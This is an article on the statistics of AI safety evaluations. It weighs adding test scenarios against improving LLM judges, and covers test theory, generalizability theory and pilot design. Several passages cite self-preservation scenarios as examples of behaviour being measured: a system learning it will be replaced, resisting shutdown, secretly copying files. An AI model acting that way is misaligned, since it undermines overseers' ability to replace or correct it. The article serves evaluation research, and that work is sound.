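# Spending a fixed evaluation budget on better scorers or on more test cases

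## The choice between more scenarios and better scoring

A safety evaluation tests an AI system by putting it in situations where it might misbehave and scoring what it does. Each situation is called a scenario and can be a prompt, a conversation or a task for an agent. The system is an AI model together with its instructions and tools, and one run of the system on one scenario is a rollout. A judge scores each rollout. The judge is usually another language model that follows a rubric, a written description of what each score means, but it can also be a classifier or a person. The result of the evaluation is an average over many scores. It is uncertain because different scenarios would have produced different scores and because the judge makes mistakes.

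Suppose a team has run such an evaluation on 100 scenarios and has money left for one improvement. It can write and run another 100 scenarios, or it can score each rollout from the existing 100 more carefully. These options reduce different errors, and choosing the wrong one can leave the result almost as inaccurate as before. Psychologists faced this choice a century ago, with exam questions and examiners instead of scenarios and judges, and most of their theory of test reliability applies here too.

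### From a scenario to a rate

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from the AI company Anthropic that works this way, with 100 rollouts in each of its published suites. For a suite on self-preservation, a language model first invents a scenario, such as one in which the system works inside a simulated company and learns that it will be replaced. The system then acts for a few turns. A judge reads the transcript and rates how strongly the behaviour is present, from 1 to 10. The tool counts a rating of 7 or more as an instance of the behaviour and reports the share of such rollouts in the suite as the rate.

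Chance affects the measured rate through the choice of scenarios, the system's behaviour on each run, and the judge's scoring. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, scores varied widely for scenarios with middling averages but hardly changed for those that nearly always or nearly never produced the behaviour. In another test, five readings of each transcript by Claude Sonnet 4 almost always gave the same score, while five readings by GPT-5 often did not. If a second reading changes one score from 7 to 6, the rate for a 100-rollout suite falls by one percentage point.

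Random variation between rollouts can produce a large apparent difference between configurations that perform about equally. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, compared two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks, scoring them with a fixed set of software tests rather than a judge. After one run each, one configuration led by 0.054, mostly because it led by 0.300 on a single task. After three runs each, the overall lead was 0.0035, and the lead on that task was zero.

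### True scores, reliability and the length of a test

Classical test theory, the oldest account of such errors, splits an observed score X into two parts:

X = T + E

T is the true score, meaning the average that a system would get over endless independent repetitions of the evaluation. E is the error of the one repetition that took place. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that reflects real differences between the systems:

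reliability = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of E)

A reliability of 0.5 means that half of the variance between systems' scores is real and half is error. Lengthening the test raises its reliability. Suppose each system takes two tests of the same kind and its scores are added. The true part of the score, T, is the same in both tests, so the sum contains 2T, which has four times the variance of T. The errors are independent and partly cancel, so their variance only doubles. If both variances start at 1, reliability rises from 0.5 to 4 / (4 + 2), or 0.67.

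Charles Spearman and William Brown published the general rule separately in 1910. If a test has reliability R, a test K times as long has reliability

K × R / (1 + (K − 1) × R)

The gains in reliability shrink quickly as a test gets longer. If a test starts at 0.5, doubling its length gives 0.67 and quadrupling it gives 0.80, but reaching 0.90 takes a test nine times as long. A test that starts out more reliable has less to gain. In an example from Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, a 50-item test has a reliability of 0.80, which rises to 0.89 with 100 items and 0.94 with 200.

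The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that the new scenarios are similar in quality to the old ones and that their errors are independent. The reliability it predicts also applies only to a particular group of systems. The same 100 scenarios can have high reliability across a mix of strong and weak systems but low reliability across five systems of similar ability, because the variance of T is smaller among the similar systems while the error is about the same.

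### The standard error and the smallest detectable difference

With only one system there is no variation between systems, and reliability has no meaning. The useful measure is then the standard error, the typical distance between the average that the team obtained and the average that endless fresh scenarios would give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the scenarios as a random draw from a much larger population and arrives at the usual formula:

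standard error = s / √n

Here n is the number of scenarios and s is the standard deviation of the individual scores. For yes-or-no scores, s is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the rate. If 20 of the team's 100 rollouts count as misbehaviour, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 20%, from about 12% to 28%. With 200 scenarios and the same rate, the standard error falls to 2.8 points and the interval is about 14% to 26%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many scenarios.

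This holds only if the scenarios are drawn independently. A team that doubles its suite by rewording its 100 existing scenarios gains much less than the formula predicts, because variants of one scenario tend to succeed or fail together. For DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage, Miller found that accounting for this correlation made the standard error about three times as large as the naive estimate.

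The team can partly decide by comparing how much each option lowers the standard error of the average score. Suppose that scores on a 10-point scale have a variance of 4, of which 1 comes from the judge's inconsistency and 3 from the scenarios and rollouts. With 100 scenarios, the standard error is √(4/100), or 0.20 points. Adding another 100 scenarios halves the variance of the average and lowers the standard error to 0.14. A perfectly consistent judge would remove only the judge's share of the variance, lowering the standard error to √(3/100), or 0.17. If the judge's errors are independent across scenarios, better scoring can lower the standard error more than doubling the scenarios does only when those errors make up more than half of the variance in scores.

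Teams often want to compare two systems. A convenient measure of a design for this purpose is its minimum detectable effect (MDE), the smallest true difference that would produce a significant result at the 5% level in 80% of repetitions.

MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error of the difference ≈ 2.8 × standard error of the difference

The 1.96 is the significance threshold. The team can call an observed difference real only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone produces a difference that large only 5% of the time. If the true difference were exactly at the threshold, half of all repetitions would fall below it. For 80% of repetitions to reach the threshold, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above it, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean.

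If two systems each misbehave in about 20% of rollouts and are tested on separate sets of 100 scenarios, each rate has a standard error of 4 points. The standard error of the difference is then √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points, and the minimum detectable effect (MDE) is 16 points. With 200 scenarios each, the MDE falls to 11 points. With 100 each, a true difference of 5 points would reach significance only about one time in seven, and only if the estimate were at least 11 points, more than twice the true difference. Jarmak warns of this exaggeration in underpowered comparisons, and advises teams to decide before the run how large a difference would change their decision and to size the evaluation to detect it.

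Measuring each scenario more precisely also lowers the MDE, up to a limit. In one of Miller's worked examples, two models answer 198 questions, and sampling ten answers per question from each model instead of one cuts the MDE from 13.2 to 7.5 points. On the same assumptions, no number of repeated answers would lower it below about 6.6, because the choice of questions still adds uncertainty. Spreading the same number of answers over ten times as many questions, with one answer each, would lower it to 4.2. However, new questions cost money to write, an expense that repeated answers avoid.

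### Errors that do not average out

A "true score" T can still be wrong, because it is an average over repetitions of the same procedure and includes any error that recurs in every repetition. In Stanford AIMS Lab's illustration, a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is perfectly reliable and always wrong. This kind of error is called bias, and averaging doesn't remove it. Reliability and the standard error measure only noise, which is the error that does average out.

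In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five language models judged one another's answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a general conversation test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 7.91 out of 10 when GPT-5.2 was the judge and 9.62 when Gemini 3 Flash was. Each average had a 95% interval of about ±0.13 points. Thousands more questions would have narrowed these intervals but would not have changed the 1.7-point gap between the judges' scores.

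Even a small scoring bias can leave little to gain from adding scenarios. Suppose the judge in the earlier example, with a 10-point scale and a variance of 4, scores everything half a point too high. The typical total error is √(0.5² + 4/100), or 0.54 points, with 100 scenarios and 0.52 points with 200.

Whether an error is noise or bias depends on what the team samples. If one judge scores every scenario, that judge's leniency is a bias because it affects every score. Across a pool of judges, some lenient and some strict, the same leniency is noise, and adding judges reduces its effect on the average score.

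### Five ways to buy better scoring

"Better scoring" can mean any of five purchases, each aimed at a different part of the judge's error.

- Repeating one judge means asking it for several ratings of each rollout and averaging them. This reduces the judge's inconsistency, the scatter that *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) attributes to random sampling in the judge's own output, and leaves its biases untouched. With a judge as steady as Claude Sonnet 4 was in the Bloom tests, the money buys almost nothing.
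- Adding different judges averages out the leniency and the peculiar preferences of each one. A bias that the whole panel shares survives, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge of their own panel.
- Using a costlier judge reduces both noise and bias on each rollout, provided that the judge really is better. Gupta and colleagues compared judges with human scores on 40 transcripts and found a rank correlation of 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Forty transcripts leave that gap uncertain, and a rank correlation would not register a judge that scored everything two points too high. Price is no guarantee either: *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) points out that a small specialized judge can be more reliable in its own field than an expensive general one.
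- Improving the rubric reduces the disagreement that comes from different readings of a vague standard. The team pays once, however many rollouts it scores afterwards, so the cost per rollout falls as the evaluation grows.
- Buying human labels for a sample of rollouts lets the team measure the judge's errors and correct the average for them. It is the only one of the five that can expose a bias common to all available judges, though a small sample of labels adds noise of its own. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares a corrected judge with human scoring alone for the same number of human labels. The corrected judge gives the more precise estimate in some conditions, above all when the judge is accurate and the true rate is near one half. Many kinds of misbehaviour are much rarer than that.

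There is no general ranking of better scoring against more scenarios, because the sources of error differ so much between evaluations. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated how much each source contributed to the variance of an average score. On 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences in overall strictness between three judges contributed 44%, and their disagreements over particular responses another 17%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the questions contributed about 80%. The contrast is extreme because MMLU has an answer key and needs no judge, but it shows that a rule based on one evaluation could be badly wrong for another. In the safety data and in a second application, to political ideology, conventional standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than standard errors that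 included all the sources of error.

### Three questions that need different designs

A team may want to know how often one system misbehaves, whether two systems differ, or how several systems rank. The same error can invalidate the answer to one of these questions but barely affect the answer to another.

When a team estimates how often one system misbehaves, every error affects the estimate in full. A lenient judge understates the rate, and an unusually provocative set of scenarios overstates it. With yes-or-no verdicts, the reported rate depends directly on the judge's sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) and specificity (the share of innocent cases it leaves unflagged). The team also has to decide which rate it means. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed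 set of questions from performance across the wider universe of similar questions. For the wider universe, adding scenarios reduces the error that comes from which ones happened to be chosen. If the team is interested only in the 100 scenarios themselves, for instance because they list acts that a system must never commit, that error doesn't arise, and only repeated rollouts and better scoring can make the estimate more precise.

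It is easier to establish whether two systems differ when both face the same scenarios. The team can then analyse the difference between their scores on each scenario, which cancels out whatever makes that scenario hard for both. Miller's formula for the standard error implies that the variance of the difference halves if the two systems' scores are equally variable and correlate at 0.5 across scenarios. In the example of two systems that misbehave 20% of the time, this lowers the MDE with 100 shared scenarios from 16 points to 11, the same reduction as adding another 100 scenarios per system, without running any more. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports cases in which pairing makes it possible to detect differences several times smaller. An evaluation that generates new scenarios for each system loses this gain.

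A judge's uniform leniency also cancels when two systems are compared. Much of the judge error that Messing found on AILuminate was of this kind, so it would affect a published safety rate much more than the difference between two systems. Leniency cancels only partly when a cut-off turns ratings into verdicts. If the cut-off is 7, a judge that rates everything one point too high wrongly passes only the rollouts that deserved a 6, and one system may have many more of those than the other. A judge's tendency to favour particular systems, known as a system-by-judge interaction, does not cancel at all.

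Reliability was invented for questions about how several systems rank, but even high reliability leaves systems with similar scores unresolved. Stanford AIMS Lab works through an example of a benchmark on which systems' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. The standard error of one system's score is then 5 × √(1 − 0.90), or about 1.6 points. If errors are independent between systems, the MDE for a pair is 2.8 × √2 × 1.6, or about 6.3 points, which is more than the standard deviation across all the systems. The number of comparisons also grows quickly as systems are added. Sixteen systems, as many as Bloom's published suites cover, form 120 pairs, and if all sixteen were equally safe, about six pairs would still differ "significantly" at the 5% level by chance.

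Judges' favouritism also matters most when the goal is to rank models. In Zhu and colleagues' MT-Bench data, three different models came first, depending on which of the five judges was used. Qwen 2.5 7B, last by the panel's consensus, tied for first when it judged itself. More questions would have made that result more precise without removing the favouritism.

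## Splitting the error of a score into its sources

Classical test theory puts all of a score's error into one term, E. To choose between more scenarios and better scoring, a team has to know how much of E comes from the scenarios and how much from the judges. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s, splits E into its sources and predicts how the error from each source shrinks as the team adds scenarios or judges.

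### From one error term to several

Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963), in *Theory of generalizability*, treated a score as one observation from a "universe" of observations and asked how well it represents the rest. The universe contains every observation the investigator would have accepted instead, such as another qualified examiner's mark for another suitable essay. A person's average over the whole universe, called the universe score, replaces the true score T. A 1972 monograph by the same three authors and Harinder Nanda gave the first comprehensive account of the theory. It grew mainly out of their research in the 1960s, according to Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*.

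The investigator decides what belongs to the universe and therefore what counts as error. Lee and Harris (2025) stress in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* that no definition is right for every purpose. Conditions that may change between repetitions of the test are sources of error, and those that stay the same become part of what the test measures.

*Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) illustrates the method with a study of psychiatric harm among disaster survivors. Two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors, and two raters scored the interviews. For anxiety, real differences between survivors had a variance of 1.84. Differences in what the two interviewers learned about particular survivors added 1.82, and the raters' disagreements about particular survivors added 0.27. A further 1.58 had no identified source. Reliability was 0.33 with one interviewer and one rater,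 and 0.56 with two of each.

The same components predict the reliability of untried designs. Reliability would rise only to 0.64 with two interviewers and ten raters, but would reach 0.82 with ten interviewers and two raters. A single error term could not have shown that adding interviewers would help more than adding raters.

The Spearman–Brown formula fails in such cases because it assumes that a longer test shrinks all of the error. In an example from Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (1992), students write essays on three topics and two raters mark every essay, which gives a reliability of 0.74. Spearman–Brown predicts 0.85 if the students write on six topics, but the correct figure is 0.82. Part of the error comes from raters who mark particular students too high or too low, and having the same two raters mark more essays does not reduce it.

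### The parts of one score

In an AI evaluation, the system takes the place of the student. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, uses this version of the theory for benchmarks that language models score. Each score is a sum:

score = overall mean + system + scenario + judge + system × scenario + system × judge + scenario × judge + residual

The × signs mark interactions (effects of particular combinations), not multiplication. Suppose rollouts in a test of self-preservation are rated from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst behaviour, and one rollout receives a 3. The score might break down as follows.

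| Part of the score | Example | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | The average over all systems, scenarios and judges | 2.0 |
| System | This system resists being shut down more than most systems do | +0.3 |
| Scenario | An email announces that the system will be replaced, which provokes most systems | +0.6 |
| Judge | This judge is lenient and gives every system lower ratings | −0.2 |
| System × scenario | News of a replacement provokes this system more than its general tendency would predict | +0.2 |
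| System × judge | This judge is especially lenient towards this system's polite style | −0.1 |
| Scenario × judge | This judge is stricter than usual about secret copying of files, which the scenario makes possible | +0.1 |
| Residual | Everything else, including chance | +0.1 |

A team can estimate how much each of these parts varies by running a pilot in which several judges score several systems on the same scenarios, although nobody can observe the parts in a single score. The variance due to one part is called a variance component. The theory assumes that the parts are uncorrelated, so the variance components add up to the total variance of the scores.

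When the system-by-scenario component is large, which of two systems is safer depends on the scenario. It can also depend on the benchmark. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the interaction between models and safety benchmarks accounted for about 59% of the random variance. The estimated reliability of a combined safety index was only 0.25. With only five models in the analysis, the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to show whether such an index is usable.

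The residual includes rerun noise, which is the change in a score when the same judge rates the same rollout again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in its judges' scores to differences between repeated ratings of the same material. The residual also includes any three-way interaction, such as one judge's unusual reading of one system's behaviour in one scenario. Averaging repeated ratings reduces rerun noise but not the three-way interaction.

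A judge can have low rerun noise and still add error in other ways. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave each response the same score both times. Its reliability was 1.000, but a consistently bad judge would have had the same reliability, so the main study varied the wording of the scoring instruction. In a simulation of that design, a judge that was perfectly consistent for any given wording had an average reliability of only 0.865 once wording counted as a source of error. In the score model, "judge" therefore means a model together with its instructions, and a pilot that keeps the instructions fixed cannot measure their effect.

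A system's behaviour varies by chance between rollouts, and how this affects the score's error depends on whether the judges share a rollout. If all the judges score the same rollout, an unusually bad one raises all of their ratings, and adding judges doesn't average this out. The variation then behaves like part of the system-by-scenario component. If each judge scores a fresh rollout, the variation belongs to the residual and shrinks with every added judge. Zhu and colleagues give this variation its own term, which shrinks only with more scenarios or more rollouts. On MT-Bench they estimated it at 0.27 for Qwen 2.5 7B and at zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the distinction matters more for some systems than for others.

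### Comparing systems on the same scenarios and judges

Suppose that systems A and B face the same n scenarios and that the same k judges score every rollout. Subtracting B's average from A's removes the overall mean and the scenario, judge and scenario-by-judge effects, because these are identical in both averages. This leaves the real difference between the systems and the three kinds of error that involve a particular system.

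Averaging shrinks each of these errors according to how many independent examples of it the design contains. The average covers n scenarios, so the system-by-scenario component falls by a factor of n. Only k judges took part, so the system-by-judge component falls by a factor of k, however many scenarios each of them scored. Each of the nk ratings has its own residual. The error variance of one system's average, for the purpose of comparing it with others, is therefore

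V = system-by-scenario / n + system-by-judge / k + residual / (nk)

Generalizability theory calls V the relative error variance. The difference between two systems has a variance of 2V, because each system contributes its own error, and the MDE is 2.8 × √(2V). Anand uses the same V but multiplies by 1.96 instead of 2.8, so the MDE is about 43% larger than Anand's figure for the same V.

Take a 5-point scale with a system-by-scenario component of 0.10, a system-by-judge component of 0.002 and a residual of 0.10. With 50 scenarios and one judge,

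V = 0.10/50 + 0.002/1 + 0.10/50 = 0.002 + 0.002 + 0.002 = 0.006

and the MDE is 2.8 × √0.012, or about 0.31 points. The system-by-judge component is 50 times smaller than each of the others, yet it supplies a third of V, because 50 scenarios have shrunk the others and nothing has shrunk it.

| Scenarios | Judges | Ratings per system | V | MDE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.0060 | 0.31 |
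| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.0040 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.0040 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.0025 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.0024 | 0.19 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.0020 | 0.18 |

Doubling either the scenarios or the judges lowers the MDE from 0.31 to 0.25. The two changes are equally effective here because the system-by-scenario and system-by-judge terms both start at 0.002, and either change halves the residual term. After that, they are no longer equally effective. A team with 100 scenarios and one judge could reach 0.19 by using five times as many scenarios, or 0.20 by adding one judge, which requires far fewer ratings. With only one judge, the MDE cannot fall below 0.18, however many scenarios the team adds.

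This limit is easy to miss because the usual standard error, s / √n, falls towards zero as scenarios are added. Scores from a single judge contain no information about how other judges would have treated the two systems, so a standard error calculated from those scores alone leaves out the system-by-judge term. In the example, the omitted term's share of V rises from a third with 50 scenarios to half with 100 and more than four fifths with 500.

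V also gives the generalizability coefficient, a counterpart to reliability equal to the variance between systems divided by that variance plus V. With one judge, this coefficient also has a ceiling that more scenarios cannot raise. Anand treats the detectable difference as the main result because it can be estimated much more precisely. V is estimated from a very large number of ratings, but the variance between systems is estimated from only one value per system. In Anand's data, the uncertainty was about ±7% for the detectable difference and over 100% for the variance between systems.

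### The larger error of a single system's score

When a team reports how one system scored, there is no second system to cancel the shared effects. The absolute error variance is therefore V plus three more terms:

absolute error variance = V + scenario / n + judge / k + scenario-by-judge / (nk)

Suppose in the worked example the scenario component is 0.30, the judge component is 0.05 and the scenario-by-judge component is 0.02. With 50 scenarios and one judge, the absolute error variance is 0.006 + 0.006 + 0.05 + 0.0004, or about 0.062. The standard error is 0.25 points, and a 95% interval extends about half a point on either side of the score. The judge's general leniency or strictness accounts for four fifths of the error variance.

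Increasing the number of scenarios from 50 to 1,000 reduces the standard error only from 0.25 to 0.23, while using four judges with 50 scenarios reduces it to 0.15. Even if the judges all agreed perfectly about which systems are safer, the team would still need several of them to report a trustworthy level of safety.

The gap between the two kinds of error is smaller when judges are similarly strict. In Brennan's essay example, with three topics and two raters, the standard error is 0.30 for comparing students and 0.35 for a student's absolute score. Brennan's raters differ little in overall strictness, unlike the judges Messing tested on AILuminate.

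A judge's leniency cancels only if the same judge scores both systems. Suppose a team scores its own system with one judge and compares the result with a competitor's published score from another judge, on the same 50 scenarios. Each average includes its own judge's leniency, and the MDE rises from 0.31 to 0.94 points. If the scenarios differ as well, no error cancels, so the relative error equals the absolute error, as Shavelson and Webb note. The MDE is then 0.99 points.

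An audit in Norwegian shows how hard it can be to establish that judges' disagreements cancel when systems are compared. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) had one language model play the user in eight safety scenarios, a second respond and a third judge the conversation. They measured each role's effect on the scores using partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.52 for the tested system, 0.28 for the simulated user and 0.25 for the judge. They argue that most of the judges' effect is on the absolute level of the scores and so drops out of comparisons. In support, they report that the more capable judges usually disagreed by no more than one step on a five-step scale, and seldom about whether a failure was critical.

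That evidence is suggestive, but the statistical model Gautam and colleagues fitted has no system-by-judge term, so it cannot show how much judge error would remain in a comparison of systems. They acknowledge that they did not measure this. They also found that changing the simulated user altered the differences between systems. An evaluation with a simulated user therefore needs another term in V, a system-by-user interaction divided by the number of simulated users.

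### Judges as a sample or as part of the definition

The system-by-judge term belongs in V only if the conclusion is meant to hold for other judges. A team can instead make one named judge part of the definition of the score. The claim is then that A scores better than B according to this judge, with these instructions, over the wider population of scenarios. In generalizability theory, such a judge is called "fixed", and judges that represent a larger pool are called "random".

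When the judge is fixed, the judge and system-by-judge effects are the same in every repetition of the evaluation, so they count as part of the universe score and not as error. The scenario-by-judge effect and the residual still contribute error, and adding scenarios reduces both. In the worked example, V becomes (0.10 + 0.10)/n. The MDE is 0.25 with 50 scenarios, 0.18 with 100 and 0.08 with 500, and it approaches zero as more are added.

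| Judges in the worked example | MDE with 50 scenarios | MDE with 500 scenarios | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, sampled from a pool | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| One judge, named in the definition | 0.25 | 0.08 | None |

The two rows use the same data and judge and differ only in how narrow the claim is. If the judge favours A's writing style, a large evaluation with a fixed judge will show very precisely that A scores better, even if most other judges would prefer B. Brennan makes the same point about essay topics. Fixing the three topics raises reliability from 0.74 to 0.88, but the investigator can no longer generalise to how students would do on other topics. Fixing both the topics and the raters would remove all error by definition, and Brennan objects that "No measurement procedure is that precise!"

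It is debatable whether judges can count as a sample. Messing treats them as fixed because researchers choose judge models deliberately and usually do not want to generalize to a population of models. Shavelson and Webb cite an older, stronger objection from the psychologist Jane Loevinger, who argued in 1965 that experts almost always select test items instead of drawing them at random, and that nobody could list the population the items supposedly come from. Both points also apply to language-model judges and to most safety scenarios.

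Shavelson and Webb use a weaker requirement than random sampling, called exchangeability: the team would expect the same results if other judges in the pool replaced the ones it chose. This can be a reasonable assumption for several current models of similar ability from different developers. It is much less reasonable for three versions of one model, because their shared preferences would make the system-by-judge component look smaller than it is across the wider pool.

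Whether an evaluation looks reliable can depend on which judges are in the pool. On MT-Bench, Anand estimated that one judge with unlimited scenarios could reach a reliability of at most 0.60 when the pool had nine judges, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. With only the six current models, the limit was 0.80. Anand concludes that a reliability figure is undetermined unless the pool of judges is stated. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a procedure for auditing generative AI, avoids this problem by reporting how the measured rate changes when one judge replaces another, instead of estimating variance components for a population of judges. It reserves generalizability theory for cases where a team can defend its choice of pool.

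There is also an intermediate case, in which the team names a panel of judges and defines the score as the panel's average. If it can afford only some of the panel, it samples from a small and complete list. Zhu and colleagues multiply the judge term by a correction for this:

judge term = judge variance / k × (K − k) / (K − 1)

K is the size of the panel and k is the number of judges used. With two judges from a panel of five, the term is 0.375 times the judge variance, compared with 0.5 times for two judges from an unlimited pool. With all five judges, the term is zero. Because Zhu and colleagues apply the formula to one system at a time, their judge variance combines each judge's general leniency with its treatment of that system.

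A team should choose the version that matches the conclusion it wants to state. A developer that wants to know whether this month's model scores worse than last month's under an unchanged procedure can fix the judge and spend the money on scenarios. A regulator comparing the safety of two companies' systems would usually want a conclusion that holds under a different judge, so the system-by-judge term has to stay in the error. Results obtained with a fixed judge also apply only to that exact judge. Gautam and colleagues treat any change of judge as creating a new measuring instrument whose scores are not directly comparable with the old ones, so a developer that replaces its judge would have to score last month's stored rollouts again before comparing the two models.

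## Estimating each source of error from a small pilot

The formulas for error variance need accurate estimates of the variance components. These components differ so much between evaluations that a team needs its own pilot to estimate them. Generalizability theory calls this pilot a G-study, and it calls using the results to predict the error of larger designs a D-study. The pilot can be small. Messing compared a small sample with a run eight times as large and found that both led to the same broad advice about where to spend the budget.

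### Every judge scores every rollout

Suppose a team wants to measure, on a scale from 1 to 5, how strongly one system resists being shut down. The team runs the system once on each of 40 scenarios and has three judges score every rollout twice, for a total of 240 ratings. This design is called crossed because every judge scores every scenario.

Crossing, or having every judge score the same items, separates a judge's strictness from the quality of the material it scored. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models each mark the same 977 Portuguese exam essays three times. The models' average marks differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although their marks all correlated about equally well with human marks (between 0.47 and 0.56). If each model had marked a different batch of essays, a low average could have meant either a strict judge or weak essays.

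The pilot should match the planned evaluation in everything the team does not intend to vary. It should use the same instructions and model settings, draw scenarios from the same source, and draw judges from the pool to which the result is meant to generalize. Each repeat rating has to come from a separate call that does not contain the earlier rating.

Measuring rare behaviour requires a larger pilot. In Messing's safety data, 94% of the responses were safe, and the judges disagreed mostly about the borderline 6%. A random pilot of 40 scenarios would contain only two or three borderline cases, too few to show how much judges disagree about them. The team can add more borderline cases, but must then weight them so that they count only in proportion to their natural share.

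### What a smaller pilot cannot separate

Each way of shrinking the pilot merges two sources of error.

| If the pilot has only one | These effects merge | The team cannot predict |
|---|---|---|
| Rating per judge and rollout | Scenario-by-judge interaction and rerun noise | The benefit of repeat ratings |
| Judge | The judge's leniency and the system's average; the judge's quirks about particular scenarios and the scenarios' real differences | The benefit of more judges |
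| Rollout per scenario | Chance variation in the system's behaviour and real differences between scenarios | The benefit of running scenarios again |
| System | The judge's general leniency and its treatment of this system; the scenario's general effect and its effect on this system | The error of a comparison between systems |

More data of the same kind does not separate sources of error that the study design mixes together. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) describes an essay-scoring study with 14,400 scores but only one for each combination of conditions, so its highest-order interaction remained mixed with random error.

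A pilot with one rollout per scenario can't separate scenario variation from rollout variation. This is harmless if the main evaluation will also use one rollout per scenario, because its error depends only on the sum of the two, which the pilot estimates correctly. The split matters when the team is deciding whether to rerun old scenarios or write new ones. Zhu and colleagues ran five rollouts on each of the 50 scenarios in MindEval, a test of simulated mental-health conversations. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the scenario component was 0.034 and the rollout component was 0.100. With only one rollout per scenario, researchers would have attributed the whole 0.134 to the scenarios, although three quarters of it came from chance variation in the system's behaviour.

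A pilot with fixed instructions misses the effect of wording, which can be much larger than rerun noise. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked LLM judges whether an agent had broken a written safety policy. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same case three times, only 0.7% of pairs of verdicts disagreed. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed a further 6.4% of its verdicts, although three human annotators had certified that the two versions meant the same thing. The same edit changed a further 9.1% of DeepSeek V3.2's verdicts.

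### From mean squares to variance components

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) summarizes the pilot in four mean squares. For the scenario mean square, the team averages the six ratings of each scenario, computes the variance of those 40 averages and multiplies it by 6, the number of ratings in each average. For the judge mean square, it computes the variance of the three judges' averages and multiplies it by 80, the number of ratings per judge. The interaction mean square measures how far each judge's average for a scenario departs from what the scenario's and the judge's overall averages predict, and is likewise scaled by the number of ratings in each average, which is 2. The repeat mean square is the variance between two ratings of one rollout by one judge, averaged over all 120 pairs.

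Each mean square mixes several components. The scenario averages differ partly because the scenarios differ and partly because the judges' errors have not fully cancelled. Statistical theory gives the expected mixture, as in this example:

| Mean square | Observed | Expected value | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 0.70 | repeat + 2 × interaction + 6 × scenario | 39 |
| Judge | 2.50 | repeat + 2 × interaction + 80 × judge | 2 |
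| Interaction | 0.10 | repeat + 2 × interaction | 78 |
| Repeat | 0.04 | repeat | 120 |

The degrees of freedom are the number of independent comparisons behind each mean square. In general, with n scenarios, k judges and r ratings per judge and rollout, the 2 becomes r, the 6 becomes k × r and the 80 becomes n × r. Shin and Raudenbush, in *Confidence Bounds and Power for the Reliability of Observational Measures*, use the same equations for observers who rate school classrooms.

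Setting each observed mean square equal to its expected value and solving from the bottom up gives the components:

- repeat = 0.04
- interaction = (0.10 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.03
- judge = (2.50 − 0.10) / 80 = 0.03
- scenario = (0.70 − 0.10) / 6 = 0.10

The scenario component is the largest, but that does not make more scenarios the best purchase. The error variance of the system's absolute score is

scenario / n + judge / k + interaction / (nk) + repeat / (nkr)

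and the judge component is the only one that the number of scenarios does not reduce.

| Scenarios | Judges | Ratings per judge | Error variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.034 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 1 | 2 | 0.034 | 0.18 |
| 80 | 1 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.14 |

With one judge and one rating, the error variance is 0.034. Doubling the number of scenarios cuts it to 0.032, while adding a second judge cuts it to 0.018. A second rating from the same judge makes almost no difference. Nearly nine tenths of the initial error variance comes from not knowing how strict the judge is compared with others in the pool. If the team instead defined the score as the one that judge would give, the judge component would no longer count as error, and doubling the number of scenarios would halve the error variance, from 0.0043 to 0.0021.

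These predictions are for one system's score. To plan a comparison, the team can run the pilot on two systems, subtract one system's rating from the other's for each combination of scenario, judge and repeat, and analyse the differences in the same way. A judge's general leniency cancels in the subtraction, so the judge component of the differences is twice the system-by-judge component. The formula above then gives the error variance of the comparison.

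### Pilots with missing ratings

The simple equations require every judge to score every rollout the same number of times, but real pilots often have gaps. Weng and colleagues could use only 245 of the 300 cases they gave to Gemini 3 Flash, because the judge's output on the rest was malformed. Some of Anand's judges returned empty answers because the limit on output length left room for a score but not for the reasoning before it. Discarding every scenario with a missing rating would remove the gaps but waste data.

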